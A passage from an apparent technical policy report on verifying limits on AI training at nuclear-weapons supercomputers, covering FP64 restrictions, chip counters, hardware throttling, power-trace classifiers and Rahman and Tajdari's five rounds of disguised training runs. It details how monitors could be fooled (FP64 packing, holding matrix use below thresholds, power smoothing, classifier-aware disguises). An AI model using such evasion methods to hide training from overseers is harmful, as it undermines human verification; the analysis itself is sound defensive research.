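| AMD MI300A (El Capitan) | 61 | 123 | 981 | 1,961 |
| Nvidia H100 | 34 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 |
| Nvidia Rubin (Mission) | 33 | 200, by emulation | 4,000 | 17,500 |

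Los Alamos National Laboratory expects each Rubin GPU to have more than 12 times the AI performance of Venado's GPUs. Over the same period, the ordinary FP64 units have not become faster.

### A machine that can only do FP64

An agreement could let a laboratory use FP64 on chips whose matrix units for shorter numbers are disabled. Chipmakers already disable parts of their chips at the factory, for example to sell cheaper versions. The draft agreement allows limits on precision but doesn't specify which chips or formats they would cover.

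Every BF16 number is also an FP64 number, so a chip limited to FP64 can still train a model, only more slowly. El Capitan's score on Linpack, the benchmark used to rank supercomputers, gives an idea of the speed. Linpack solves an enormous set of linear equations in FP64 and, like training, spends most of its time multiplying matrices. According to Lockwood's *El Capitan*, the machine sustained 1.742 × 10¹⁸ operations a second for 6,306 seconds, a total of about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. A training run of that size would need advance approval under the draft.

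Limited to FP64, El Capitan would need 1.8 years for 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 26 days, but less than a week for 10²⁴. The limit would slow it about 25 times, well short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart would like. A machine big enough for serious weapons work in FP64 can also break the draft's ban at that precision.

Someone cheating could do somewhat better by packing two short numbers into one FP64 number, which has enough digits for both. If a program stores *a* + 2ᵏ*b* as one number and multiplies it by *c*, the result contains both *ac* and *bc*, which don't overlap if *k* is large enough. The same method works for whole matrices. FP64 has room for two products of 8-bit integers and their running sums, so in principle packing could cut El Capitan's time from 1.8 years to about 11 months.

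Restricting chips to FP64 would be much more effective on newer hardware. A Rubin GPU limited to its ordinary FP64 units would be about 500 times slower than in FP8. At half their peak FP64 speed, 10,000 of these restricted GPUs would take 70 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 19 years to reach 10²⁶.

### Counting which circuits are busy

A monitor could leave the chips intact and record which units they use. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have built-in counters that measure the share of time the FP64 units, the matrix units and the main processing cores are active. The Kempner Institute, an AI institute at Harvard, explains in *Workload Classification & Health States* how its KempnerPulse tool turns such counters into labels.

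KempnerPulse first checks whether the matrix units are active at least 50% of the time and the cores at least 60%. If so, it labels the job "tensor-heavy compute", its category for training or large-scale inference. A weaker rule catches jobs with matrix units active 15% of the time and cores 40%. If neither rule matches, it tests for scientific work, which requires FP64 activity of at least 20% and core activity of at least 50%. A simulation that makes moderate use of the matrix units would therefore count as matrix work even if its FP64 units were also busy.

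The institute built KempnerPulse to help honest users get the most out of their GPUs, and a cheat who knew its rules could easily get round them. If he held the matrix units at 14% and kept the FP64 units busy with pointless calculations, the tool would label the job as scientific. A machine with as many H100s as El Capitan has chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day at 14% of its peak 8-bit speed.

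Adding up the matrix activity over a year would be more useful than labelling each moment. The total, multiplied by the chips' peak speed, is an upper limit on the low-precision arithmetic the machine can have done, however the operator arranged the work. For the same machine, average activity below 3.6% would rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the matrix units. Ruling out 10²⁴ FLOP would require an average below 0.036%, which a laboratory could easily exceed by running a language model for its staff. The monitor would also have to add any training that could have run on the FP64 units.

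Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, suggest matrix-unit activity as an extra signal for monitors, but say that the hardware must protect readings from forgery. A yearly total would reveal less than a live feed because it would hide when the laboratory was busy, though a sudden change in the balance between FP64 and matrix work might still hint at a new code.

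### Physics in eight bits

Counters and disabled circuits both rely on the assumption that physics uses FP64 units and AI uses the others. That assumption was fairly safe for older machines but is becoming less so, because programmers can now use the Ozaki scheme to get FP64 results from low-precision matrix units.

It works like long multiplication. To compute 1234 × 5678 with a machine that can only multiply two-digit numbers, split each number in half:

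1234 × 5678 = (12 × 56) × 10,000 + (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 + 34 × 78 = 7,006,652.

The Ozaki scheme multiplies FP64 matrices by cutting each one into slices that hold a few bits of every number. It multiplies the slices on the matrix units, then scales the products and adds them in higher precision. Each small product is exact, so the total is exact as well. With seven bits per slice, an FP64 matrix needs eight slices. Multiplying every slice of one matrix by every slice of the other would take 64 products, but about 36 are enough, because the others affect only digits beyond the precision of FP64.

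An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second. Emulating one FP64 operation takes 36 of them, so the chip could emulate about 55 trillion FP64 operations a second, not far below the 67 trillion of its own FP64 matrix units. On a Rubin GPU, emulation is six times as fast as the ordinary FP64 units. A laboratory that buys Rubin chips therefore has good reason to run some of its most exact calculations on the circuits that a precision limit would disable, and KempnerPulse would classify those calculations as deep learning.

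Emulation speeds up the multiplication of large matrices, which matters for some equation solvers in physics codes. It helps much less with cell-by-cell updates of a grid, where the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. How much a weapons laboratory would use emulation depends on codes that outsiders can't see, so the monitor would have to rely on the operator's account or allow for a lot of matrix activity.

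Chipmakers have strong reasons to keep favoring low-precision arithmetic over FP64. They earn far more from AI companies than from laboratories, and FP64 circuits take up space that could go to low-precision matrix units. Nvidia's 2025 B300 performs little more than one trillion FP64 operations a second, down from 37 trillion on its predecessor, the B200. AMD still designs supercomputer chips with strong FP64 performance, but those chips also do AI arithmetic.

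A precision rule would be even less useful for signals intelligence. The converters that digitise radar and radio signals often produce only 8 to 16 bits per sample, so processing the samples in FP64 has little benefit. Correlating many signals at once is also a matrix multiplication, which matrix units do well. A hall that searches intercepted signals could keep its low-precision units busy all year without training anything. Surrogate models also use low precision legitimately, but training them takes so little computing that it would barely add to a yearly total.

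### Chips that slow only some programs

A chip might instead slow AI programs by limiting some other resource that they need more than simulations do. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) look for such resources in a GPU's memory system. They want to slow a dangerous AI model while it is running, without shutting down the whole chip.

Researchers ran the main calculations of language-model inference on a software simulation of an Nvidia A100, cutting one resource at a time to as little as an eighth of its normal level. Inference has two phases, which respond to different cuts. In the first, prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt at once, using large matrix multiplications that repeatedly fetch the same data from the L2 cache, a fast memory shared by the whole chip. Shrinking this cache to an eighth of its normal size cut prefill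 speed by up to 80%. In the second, decode, the model generates one token at a time and does little arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches. Decode hardly needs the larger cache, but making the cache eight times slower to respond cut decode speed by 80%.

They then applied four such limits to six ordinary GPU programs, from scientific computing, graphics and file conversion. Most slowed down far less than the language model, whereas disabling some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything. But one program, FDTD3d, also lost performance when they restricted shared memory, the small fast memory inside each core. FDTD3d updates each cell of a three-dimensional grid from its neighbours, as many weapons codes do.

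Ma and Forzani found that the three limits on the L2 cache were more selective, so a chip for a weapons laboratory could use those and leave shared memory unrestricted. It is uncertain whether a real weapons code would still run well under those limits, because the six programs are short samples that Nvidia publishes for programmers. In the tin simulation, a single FP64 quantity for one chip's 17 million cells takes about 136 megabytes, more than three times the A100's cache. A code that already fetches most of its data from main memory may not slow down much, but one that carefully reuses small pieces of the grid could slow down a lot.

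The experiments also tested only inference. Training would probably respond like prefill, because it consists mostly of large matrix multiplications. Some combinations of limits did more than an 80% cut, but a cut of that size makes a program five times slower, and a state could make up for such a loss with more chips or more time. The proposal also assumes that nobody can alter the circuits inside the chip, which is reasonable for a company's data centre but much less so for a weapons laboratory with its own chip experts.

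Rahman and Tajdari propose combining a classifier that identifies what each chip is doing with hardware that automatically slows forbidden work. For the hardware, they cite *Differential architecture*, a 2026 paper on chips that limit the performance of targeted applications. The classifier would need to be very reliable, because a false alarm could slow a warhead simulation that had already been running for weeks.

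### What a laboratory would give up

Limiting El Capitan to FP64 would be inconvenient but not disastrous. The grid codes would run about as fast as before. Surrogates would take 25 times as long to train, but they train so quickly now that the wait would still be short. The laboratory's use of language models would suffer most, because they would answer slowly and tie up many more chips.

A weapons laboratory could keep a separate, smaller set of unrestricted chips. If training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP were banned, the parties could leave a set of 1,000 H100-equivalents largely unwatched. Even with two numbers packed into one, the rest of El Capitan would need 11 months of uninterrupted training to reach that limit. The monitor could therefore rule out a run within a given year by verifying only about a tenth of the machine's hours, and the laboratory might accept those terms.

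Mission would be a much harder case. Without its low-precision units, a Rubin GPU would lose both its AI performance and its emulated FP64, and its ordinary FP64 speed is only about half that of the older MI300A. Los Alamos would have paid for a lot of silicon it could not use, and would probably demand an exemption or a different chip.

*Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) shows how export rules could steer companies towards designing gaming chips that are inherently limited at AI. It also finds that theoretical computing speed alone poorly predicts how fast a chip will run a language model, and that adding limits on other design features makes the prediction up to 42 times tighter. An agreement could similarly define a physics chip, with fast FP64 and high memory bandwidth but no low-precision matrix units. A few governments would be almost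 the only customers, and they would have to pay for the design themselves.

Using physics chips would not prevent a forbidden run at the draft's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a useful weapons computer built from them could still complete one within days or weeks.

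## Power traces from open supercomputers

Since even chips designed for physics could complete a forbidden training run, a monitor also needs to know what the computer is doing. Electricity use is one of the few things a monitor can measure without touching the computer. Unclassified computing centres have studied it for more than a decade, mostly to save energy or to catch users who break the rules. Hardly any of those users were trying to hide anything, so the centres' results are probably better than a monitor could expect at a defence site.

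### Why programs draw power differently

A chip uses energy each time its circuits switch, so a GPU that is multiplying matrices draws far more power than one that is waiting for data. In training, thousands of GPUs alternate between computing and waiting almost together at every step. *EasyRider* (2026), which describes a design for a rack's power supply, reports that an H100's power draw falls by 80% within milliseconds when it stops computing to communicate. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so if all 20,000 in the imagined hall paused together, the hall's draw would fall by about 11 megawatts and then recover, roughly once a second.

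Other patterns overlap with this cycle. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes power fluctuating 5 to 30 times per second within the high-power part of each cycle, as well as pauses while all the GPUs wait for a checkpoint. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) attributes fast fluctuations to slow GPUs that delay the rest and to idle gaps while one chip waits for another's output.

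These power swings can reach hundreds of megawatts at the largest sites, according to *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026). Instruments outside the site may detect them. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle per second.

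The chips in a grid simulation also pause to communicate, but they exchange only the edges of their blocks, not gradients for a whole model. If the 17 million cells on each chip in El Capitan's tin simulation formed a cube, only about 2% of them would lie on its surface. The pauses could therefore be too short to register on a slow meter.

Simulations also have longer phases, such as reading the input, writing results to disk and running some of the work on CPUs. Jain and colleagues recorded LSMS, a program that calculates how electrons behave in materials. Only its matrix inversion step runs on the GPU. The GPU draws close to its idle power of 170 watts for most of each cycle, which lasts tens of seconds, then briefly exceeds its rated power.

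### Recognising a program by its current

*Power Signatures of High-Performance Computing Workloads* (Nazor, Hsu and colleagues, 2014) used 255 recordings to show that a short summary of a power trace can capture a program's behaviour. The next step was to identify programs from such summaries. Copos and Peisert wrote *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) to help supercomputing centres catch abuse, such as a 2014 case in which researchers mined digital currency on a publicly funded machine.

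The experiments ran between 2015 and 2017 on a rack of 36 nodes at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A single sensor on the rack's power supply recorded the current 120 times a second. Each of 12 benchmarks, small programs that imitate scientific codes, was run 50 times. The recordings were cut into eight-second stretches, and each stretch was described by features such as its maximum, spread and frequencies. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, was trained to identify the program from these features.

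Copos and Peisert report precision of up to 97% and recall of 95%. Precision is the share of the classifier's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of a program's stretches that it finds. Results varied widely between programs. Two were too short to classify. Of the other ten, the classifier identified three perfectly, but it found only 3% of the stretches from one that solves linear equations. Only 17% of the stretches it labelled as a sorting program came from that program. Programs that drew nearly constant power were particularly hard to tell apart.

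Real racks often run several jobs at once. Copos and Peisert simulated this by adding power recordings together, and average accuracy fell as they added more. But they could still identify one demanding program, MINIFE, with about 93% precision and recall alongside ten others.

In 2021, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues tested the same idea on a single IBM server in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, using meters at the wall socket that took 200 readings a second. They ran benchmarks from one of the same collections, and their classifier compared each new stretch of readings with the most similar known ones. Its combined score for precision and recall was 98% for versions of the benchmarks whose parts shared memory, but 85% for those whose parts exchanged messages. Reorganising a program without changing its purpose can evidently make it harder to recognise.

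In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used data from 3,430 jobs on a cluster with 448 Nvidia V100 GPUs. Each job trained one of 26 kinds of neural network, and the data included seven readings from each GPU, such as its power, temperature and memory use. A random forest identified the right kind of network 93% of the time from one minute of data, sampled about nine times a second. It did worse on the first minute of a job, possibly because different networks were all loading data in much the same way. The 93% may be slightly too high, because a job on several GPUs produced several similar recordings, and some may have been in the training data while others were in the test data.

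All the labelled jobs at MIT were AI training, so they can't show whether a simulation would look different. Govind, Bhalachandra and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Power Signatures of HPC Workloads*, compared the two kinds of program on Perlmutter, an open supercomputer at the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California. The simulations drew more power on average than the machine-learning programs, whose power draw fluctuated regularly at the end of each epoch, a complete pass through the training data.

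Neither difference would help much in identifying a frontier training run. Developers of large models work hard to keep their chips busy, so average power could be as high as in a simulation. They also train large language models on most of the text only once or a few times, so there are few epochs to detect.

Another weakness of a classifier with a fixed list of programs is that it must match every job to a program on the list. Karimi (2024), in *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, grouped more than 60,000 jobs from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, by their power profiles. The method can also flag a job that fits no existing group. *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* (2024), also from Oak Ridge, reports more than 85% accuracy in identifying unknown profiles. That is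 accurate enough for managing a power budget, but a monitor could still miss roughly one unfamiliar job in seven.

### Simulations that look like training

In their 2026 work, Jain and colleagues used hardware closer to that in a modern weapons laboratory. They read the energy counter on AMD's MI300X, a close relative of the chips in El Capitan, every one to two milliseconds. Their 18 workloads included simulations, AI programs and mixtures of the two. For each workload, they took the readings above half the chip's rated power and counted how many fell into each narrow band of power. They then grouped workloads whose readings were spread similarly across the bands.

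The groups mixed physics simulations with AI training. Training an image-recognition network was in the group with the most power spikes, along with LAMMPS, which simulates molecules, and LULESH, a small Livermore program that simulates a blast wave. Training a language model was in a middle group with MILC, which simulates the particles inside atomic nuclei. MILC was also the closest match for a language model that was new to the method, and their profiles were almost identical. On a smaller grid, however, MILC moved to the group with the fewest spikes, so even a correct profile for a program may fit only some of its inputs.

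Part of this overlap comes from the method, which Jain and colleagues used to predict how a program's power would respond to a lower clock speed, with an average error of 4%. Their counts ignore the order of the readings, so a regular one-second cycle produces the same counts as a random sequence of the same values. A monitor looking for a steady rhythm would use information that this method discards.

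But a simulation can have a steady rhythm too. In the tin simulation, 20 FP64 quantities per cell would take up about 2.7 gigabytes on each chip, which an MI300A can read from memory in about half a millisecond. A code that passed over this data a few hundred times per time step would repeat its cycle perhaps every 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. With about two thousand passes, which is conceivable if the code repeatedly solves for the flow of radiation, the cycle would last about a second, like a training step. The dips in power might be shallower than in training, but outsiders have no recordings from weapons codes to check this.

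Slower readings are still somewhat useful. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, by Cankur, Austin and colleagues, covers 75,703 jobs that ran on Perlmutter in March 2025, with readings every ten seconds. In a typical job that used only FP64 units, average GPU use was about 40% of its peak, compared with about 75% for jobs that combined FP32 and matrix units, a mixture more typical of AI. GPU use was therefore steadier in the second group. Use and power were closely related across jobs, so a steady power draw is evidence of AI, but weak evidence, partly because the counters record which circuits a job used and not what the job was for. Another 18% of jobs used both FP64 and matrix units, and many of those were probably simulations.

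Most of these jobs were also tiny compared with a frontier training run. About 85% of them ran on a single node with four GPUs, and Perlmutter limits jobs to 48 hours. A monitor would have to apply the results to jobs thousands of times larger.

### Equipment that smooths the power

Large swings strain the electricity grid, so data-centre engineers are trying to remove them. With the *EasyRider* power supply, the grid sees the 80% drop as a gradual change over tens of seconds. The effect on a monitor's signal is easy to estimate for a simple filter. If the power swings by an amount *A* with a period *T*, and the filter takes a time τ to respond, the remaining swing is about

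*A* × *T* ÷ (4τ).

A filter with a ten-second response time would reduce the hall's 11-megawatt swing, which repeats every second, to about 0.3 megawatts. A sensitive meter might still detect it by averaging over thousands of cycles, but a slower filter would leave even less.

Software can also even out the load. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that runs alongside training and draws up to 800 watts to do this. On a training cluster that spanned a whole region of data centres, the program completely removed the pulses caused by training.

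A power supply like EasyRider hides the swings from a meter on the incoming cable, but a meter between the supply and the chips would still detect them. The monitor would need access to the inside of the rack, which a weapons laboratory would be much less willing to give. Software smoothing, by contrast, changes how much power the chips themselves draw, so a meter closer to them may not help.

Power smoothing would be difficult to ban. Some new data-centre projects have already failed to win approval because of the grid instability that training can cause, so an honest operator has a good reason to install smoothing. A weapons laboratory also has a good reason, because smoothing would hide the pattern of its simulations from a rival measuring its power use. Installing it is therefore not evidence of cheating, although it would make it easier to disguise a workload deliberately.

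### What a foreign monitor could learn

The owner of a supercomputer can recognise its programs from their power traces, and a foreign monitor could recognise secret programs the same way. According to Copos and Peisert, 10 to 50 applications make up 60% to 80% of the work at many scientific centres. A weapons laboratory may depend on even fewer, and it keeps them for decades. The monitor could not ask the laboratory to run each code 50 times for reference, but she would not always need these runs. She could sort unlabelled traces into groups, as Karimi did, to estimate how many important codes there are and notice when a new one appears. She could also buy similar chips and record the power traces of public programs such as LULESH, in case the secret codes behave like them.

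The traces could also reveal details of a calculation. The MIT classifier distinguished versions of the same network with different numbers of layers. For a physics code, a monitor may be able to guess the resolution from the energy used. A job with a familiar profile and sixteen times the usual energy might be the same three-dimensional simulation with cells half as wide. She might then infer that a warhead's designers had begun to study something in more detail, though she would learn nothing directly about the warhead.

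The table gives rough expectations for different meters in a hall without smoothing.

| Readings | About training | About the classified work |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site, once a year | An upper limit on total computing | How heavily the state uses the hall |
| Whole site, every hour | When long, heavy jobs begin and end | The timing of design studies and emergencies |
| Whole site, a few per second | The cycle of a run that fills much of the hall | The rhythm and phases of the largest simulations |
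| One rack, about 100 per second | Signs of smaller runs | Which program is running, and perhaps changes in its input |
| One chip, 1,000 per second or more | Whether that chip appears to be training | The sequence of steps inside the code |

A yearly energy total can rule out a violation if the hall is lightly used. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (Cornelius, Cross and colleagues, 2025) analysed a year of data from Polaris, an open supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. Its jobs used on average at most about a quarter of the GPUs' maximum power, and the GPUs draw half of that when idle. If the hall of 20,000 H100s had the same average, a year's energy above idle would be enough for 52 days of work at full power. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic takes 58 days, so the total would narrowly rule it out. The total could not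 rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes 14 hours.

Even the limit for the larger run could fail, because chips do more arithmetic per unit of energy at lower clock speeds. When Jain and colleagues cut the clock by 38%, the program most sensitive to clock speed among those they describe took only 34% longer, so it probably used less energy overall. An energy saving of about a tenth would fit the forbidden run into the 52-day budget. The monitor would have to base her limit on the chips' most efficient setting, and far fewer halls would then pass.

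Hourly readings would show whether one heavy job had been running for months, which would look unusual at an open centre. *Power Consumption Trends in Supercomputers* (2024) covers six months on Perlmutter and an older machine, Cori, whose power varied considerably and always stayed well below the maximum. But a weapons laboratory also runs simulations for months, and these could produce the same hourly readings. Detecting a one-second cycle requires more than two readings a second.

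Metering power for the whole site helps hide small jobs. If 20,000 chips each swing by 560 watts at unrelated times, most of the swings cancel out. The combined fluctuation grows only with the square root of the number of chips, so it is about 80 kilowatts, compared with 11 megawatts when the chips swing together. A language model answering questions from staff, or a few hundred small simulations, would largely disappear into the total. The biggest simulations would still be visible, and they may well be the ones the laboratory most wants to hide.

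Slow sampling also gives incomplete protection, because a rate that sounds harmless can still be informative if the monitor has enough meters. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) describes how Oak Ridge took more than 100 kinds of reading once a second from each of Summit's 4,626 nodes. Analysts used them to study the power characteristics of over 840,000 jobs. Those readings came from inside the machine, and a single meter on the site's power cable would reveal far less.

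### Reporting less

The operator could agree to fast measurements if the monitor received only a summary. An instrument could measure power twice a second but report only one number a day, the strength of any steady cycle in the range typical of training. The monitor would not see when jobs started and stopped or how long their phases lasted. But if the number rose, she would have no trace to examine and would have to ask the operator what had run that day.

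A daily yes or no would reveal even less, with at most 365 answers a year. However, if one important simulation regularly triggered a yes, the answers could leak the days on which it ran. A single answer per year would avoid most of that leakage, but the monitor might not learn of a 14-hour run until long after it finished.

A monitor who receives only a yes or no would also lose the chance to find mistakes. With stored traces, she could apply a better method later or notice that the detector had stopped responding, as Kimpson's did when its threshold rose too high. Without them, she and the operator would both have to trust the instrument, a problem also found in devices for inspecting nuclear warheads. Both sides would also have to agree in advance on what happens after a yes. If the laboratory's main simulation has a cycle like that of training, the answer could be yes almost every day,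 and the monitor would have to ask for the detailed readings that the yes-or-no answer was meant to keep private.

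## A classifier tested against disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari, of MIRI and the University of Virginia, built a classifier to detect training, then spent five rounds disguising training runs to evade it and improving the classifier in response. The studies at open supercomputing centres included no such attempts to fool a classifier.

### Nine readings from each chip

Software can monitor Nvidia's GPUs through a standard interface called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of its readings once a second: how busy the processor and its memory were, how much memory was in use, the power, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going to and from the host computer. These readings contain no code, training data or model parameters, and collecting them doesn't noticeably slow a program.

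That should satisfy most customers of a cloud company. A weapons laboratory would worry more, particularly about the memory reading. If a simulation stores 20 FP64 quantities per cell, each cell takes 160 bytes. Anyone who knew this could use the reading to work out the number of cells on each chip, which would be in the millions, to within several thousand.

The experiment consisted of 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, and took about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 trained a model, and 421 of those were disguised. Another 352 were inference. The remaining 185 were scientific programs, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idling and a few other jobs. The average run lasted less than three minutes.

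The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. It uses 166 features computed from 30 seconds of readings, including the average power, how much the power varies, and how closely the readings repeat after a few seconds. The version meant for deployment first checks whether the work is AI and then whether it is training. The second step does not use absolute levels of power and memory, which depend on the chip and which a cheater could adjust.

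One reading per second is too slow to follow a one-second training cycle, so the classifier must depend mostly on slower patterns. Some of its features describe how memory fills in the first 30 seconds of a job. A frontier training run lasts for months, and its memory may fill this way only when it starts or restarts after a crash.

Over the whole collection, the classifier labeled 98.2% of the 30-second stretches correctly. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the data used to build the classifier, its accuracy on that model was still above 99%. But all nine models came from Nvidia, and El Capitan uses AMD chips.

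### Five rounds of disguise

In each round, Rahman and Tajdari devised disguises aimed at the classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it with examples of them. This produced 20 families of disguise. Some changed how heavily a program used the chip, others imitated permitted work, and four spread the training over several GPUs. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they left one family at a time out of its examples and tested it on that family.

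The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected, from the hardest family in each round to the easiest.

| Round | Families | Before retraining | After retraining on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 6 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 2 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 3 | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 4 | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
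| 5, classifier known to the evader | 2 | 6–100% | 43–87% |

After retraining, the classifier detected 95.2% of unseen disguises on average, or 92.2% with the fifth round included. Once it had seen examples of a disguise, it detected every case. The low end of each range matters more than the average, because a cheat would use the disguise that worked best.

The rates before retraining may be closer to what a real monitor would face. Rahman and Tajdari wrote the disguises themselves, so they always had examples of the latest one to retrain on. At a weapons laboratory, the operator would have years to find weaknesses in the installed classifier, and wouldn't give the monitor examples of any disguise that worked.

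In the fifth round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings and hid up to 94% of the training from it. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. Under an arms control agreement, though, such access could be normal, because a laboratory that let a foreign instrument into a secret hall would probably insist on inspecting its software to check that it wasn't being used to spy.

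The monitor did best on runs that used several GPUs, and these results matter most because frontier training needs thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari think communication between the chips reveals such runs, and say the classifier learned to recognise traffic on the fast links between GPUs. None of the nine readings measures those links directly, so the classifier presumably picked up the traffic's effect on power and activity. The largest runs used eight GPUs in one machine. Training on thousands of chips would plausibly be even harder to disguise, but nobody has published a test of this.

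Disguises also slow training. Rahman and Tajdari believe the slowdown would make disguises unviable at frontier scale. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises of their own and found that they cut training speed by 28 to 69%. With a 69% cut, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the 20,000-chip hall would take about 190 days instead of 58, a delay that a patient state could accept.

### How little physics was in the test

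Only 65 of the 1,404 runs were scientific computing, such as Fourier transforms and n-body simulations, which track many particles that attract one another. None was a production weapons code. The appendix reports detection by type of disguise but gives no separate error rate for the scientific programs.

The 3.06% false alarm rate covers all 537 runs that weren't training. About two thirds of those were AI inference, and only 65, or 12%, were scientific programs. If all runs were equally long, the error rate on scientific programs could have been anywhere from zero, if none of the false alarms came from them, to about 25%, if all of them did. Even a perfect record on 65 independent runs would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 5%, and these runs weren't independent, because they repeated a small number of programs.

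The classifier may also have learned to associate non-AI work with low memory and power use, which weigh heavily in its first decision. Idle chips and short benchmarks may use little memory or power, whereas a weapons simulation is likely to fill the memory and run at high power for weeks. A classifier trained on few such programs could easily mistake one for AI.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that training is hard to hide because of the energy it requires. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as just running the model on it, because of the backward pass. An evader can spread this energy use over time but can't avoid it. They therefore expect energy to become more important to the classifier as evaders learn to hide the other signs of training.

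The argument compares training with inference on the same amount of text, so it doesn't apply to simulations, which process no text. Simulations, like those at NERSC, may also draw more power than machine-learning programs. A classifier that treats high energy use as a sign of training could therefore become less reliable in a hall that runs weapons simulations.

The number of operations a chip performs per byte fetched from memory might separate physics from training better than it separates inference from training. On an H100, Rahman and Tajdari compared this ratio for training and for 286 set-ups for inference and similar AI work, and 101 of those set-ups fell within the training range. A grid simulation that spends most of its time waiting for memory should have a much lower ratio. But the nine readings don't include this measure, and a laboratory that used emulated FP64 would probably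 raise its ratio.

More detailed readings might help tell the two workloads apart. According to Rahman and Tajdari, WAVE, a 2026 system by Xu and colleagues, uses 24 counters for each small piece of a GPU program and identifies families of inference with 87–93% accuracy. The profiling tool it relies on makes programs take 13 to 54 times as long, so a month-long simulation would take more than a year. The monitor could also learn from the counters the order in which a secret code performs its operations.

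Making a classifier better at catching disguised training can also increase false alarms. Some of the disguises imitated scientific programs, so a classifier that learns to detect them may start to flag real scientific programs too. Rahman and Tajdari don't give false-alarm rates for the separate rounds, so it is hard to tell whether this happened with their classifier.

Kimpson tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings. The first, trained only on undisguised workloads, wrongly flagged 2.4% of the stretches in which a language model was reading prompts as training, and it completely missed one of three runs with hidden training. The second was also trained on disguised workloads. It caught all three runs but wrongly flagged every stretch of prompt reading as training.

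### 880,000 false alarms a day

Suppose the monitor used Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to judge each chip in a hall of 10,000 every 30 seconds. She would get 28.8 million judgements a day. If no chip was training and 3.06% of the judgements were wrong, about 880,000 a day would be false alarms.

If the errors were random, she could investigate only when the same chip raised five alarms in a row. The chance of five false alarms in a row is 0.0306⁵, so this would happen less than once a day in the whole hall. Undisguised training would usually trigger this rule within a few minutes.

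She could also add up the alarms from all the chips. If the errors were random, the daily total would rarely differ from 880,000 by more than about 2,000. Thirty-two chips training all day would add about 88,000 alarms. That is just enough chips for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so with random errors she could use the classifier to enforce even the draft agreement's very low limit.

Combining readings helps against disguises too. If the classifier recognised a disguised run in 43% of half-minutes, it would raise about 1,240 alarms a day for each chip involved, compared with 88 by chance. But the 43% is an average over three versions of one disguise, and the operator would use the version that raised the fewest alarms.

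All this fails if the errors aren't random. A simulation repeats similar operations for weeks on thousands of chips, so if it looks like training in one half-minute, it will probably look like training in the next. One misclassified simulation occupying a tenth of the hall would produce 2.9 million alarms a day. They would come in unbroken runs, as they do in real training, so no rule about consecutive alarms would remove them.

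Rahman and Tajdari's figures do not clearly show how common this would be. They report a 3.06% false-alarm rate, but also 100% accuracy on undisguised runs when the classifier had learned from other runs on the same GPU. None of the non-training runs was disguised, so these figures are hard to reconcile unless the errors were scattered within runs and the classifier judged most of each run correctly. In that case, combining readings would work well for programs like those the classifier had learned from.

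A weapons code would be new to the classifier. In the test closest to that situation, the classifier learned from all but one of the undisguised programs and then judged the one left out. Its average accuracy was 97.6%. There were about 90 such programs, so that average could come from occasional mistakes on many of them or from almost constant mistakes on two. A monitor could tolerate only the occasional mistakes.

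Kimpson and colleagues use a more careful method to combine readings from their power meter, and it has the same weakness. They score each five-minute stretch by how strongly it resembles training, then compare the score with 5,000 scores from stretches of permitted work. If *k* of those are at least as high, they calculate

*p* = (1 + *k*) ÷ 5,001 and *e* = 1 ÷ (2√*p*).

The method multiplies the values of *e* from successive stretches and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. An ordinary stretch with *p* = 0.5 multiplies the product by about 0.7, and one with *p* = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. For permitted work, *e* averages 1, so if the stretches are independent, the chance that the product ever exceeds 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long monitoring continues. Against the disguise that best evaded the meter, the method caught 44% of simulated runs within an hour and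 87% within a day.

Suppose every stretch of a warhead simulation scores higher than all 5,000 comparison stretches. Each simulation stretch then multiplies the total by about 35, and the alarm sounds after ten minutes. The monitor could add the simulation to the comparison set so that high scores counted as normal, but real training with similar scores would then look normal too.

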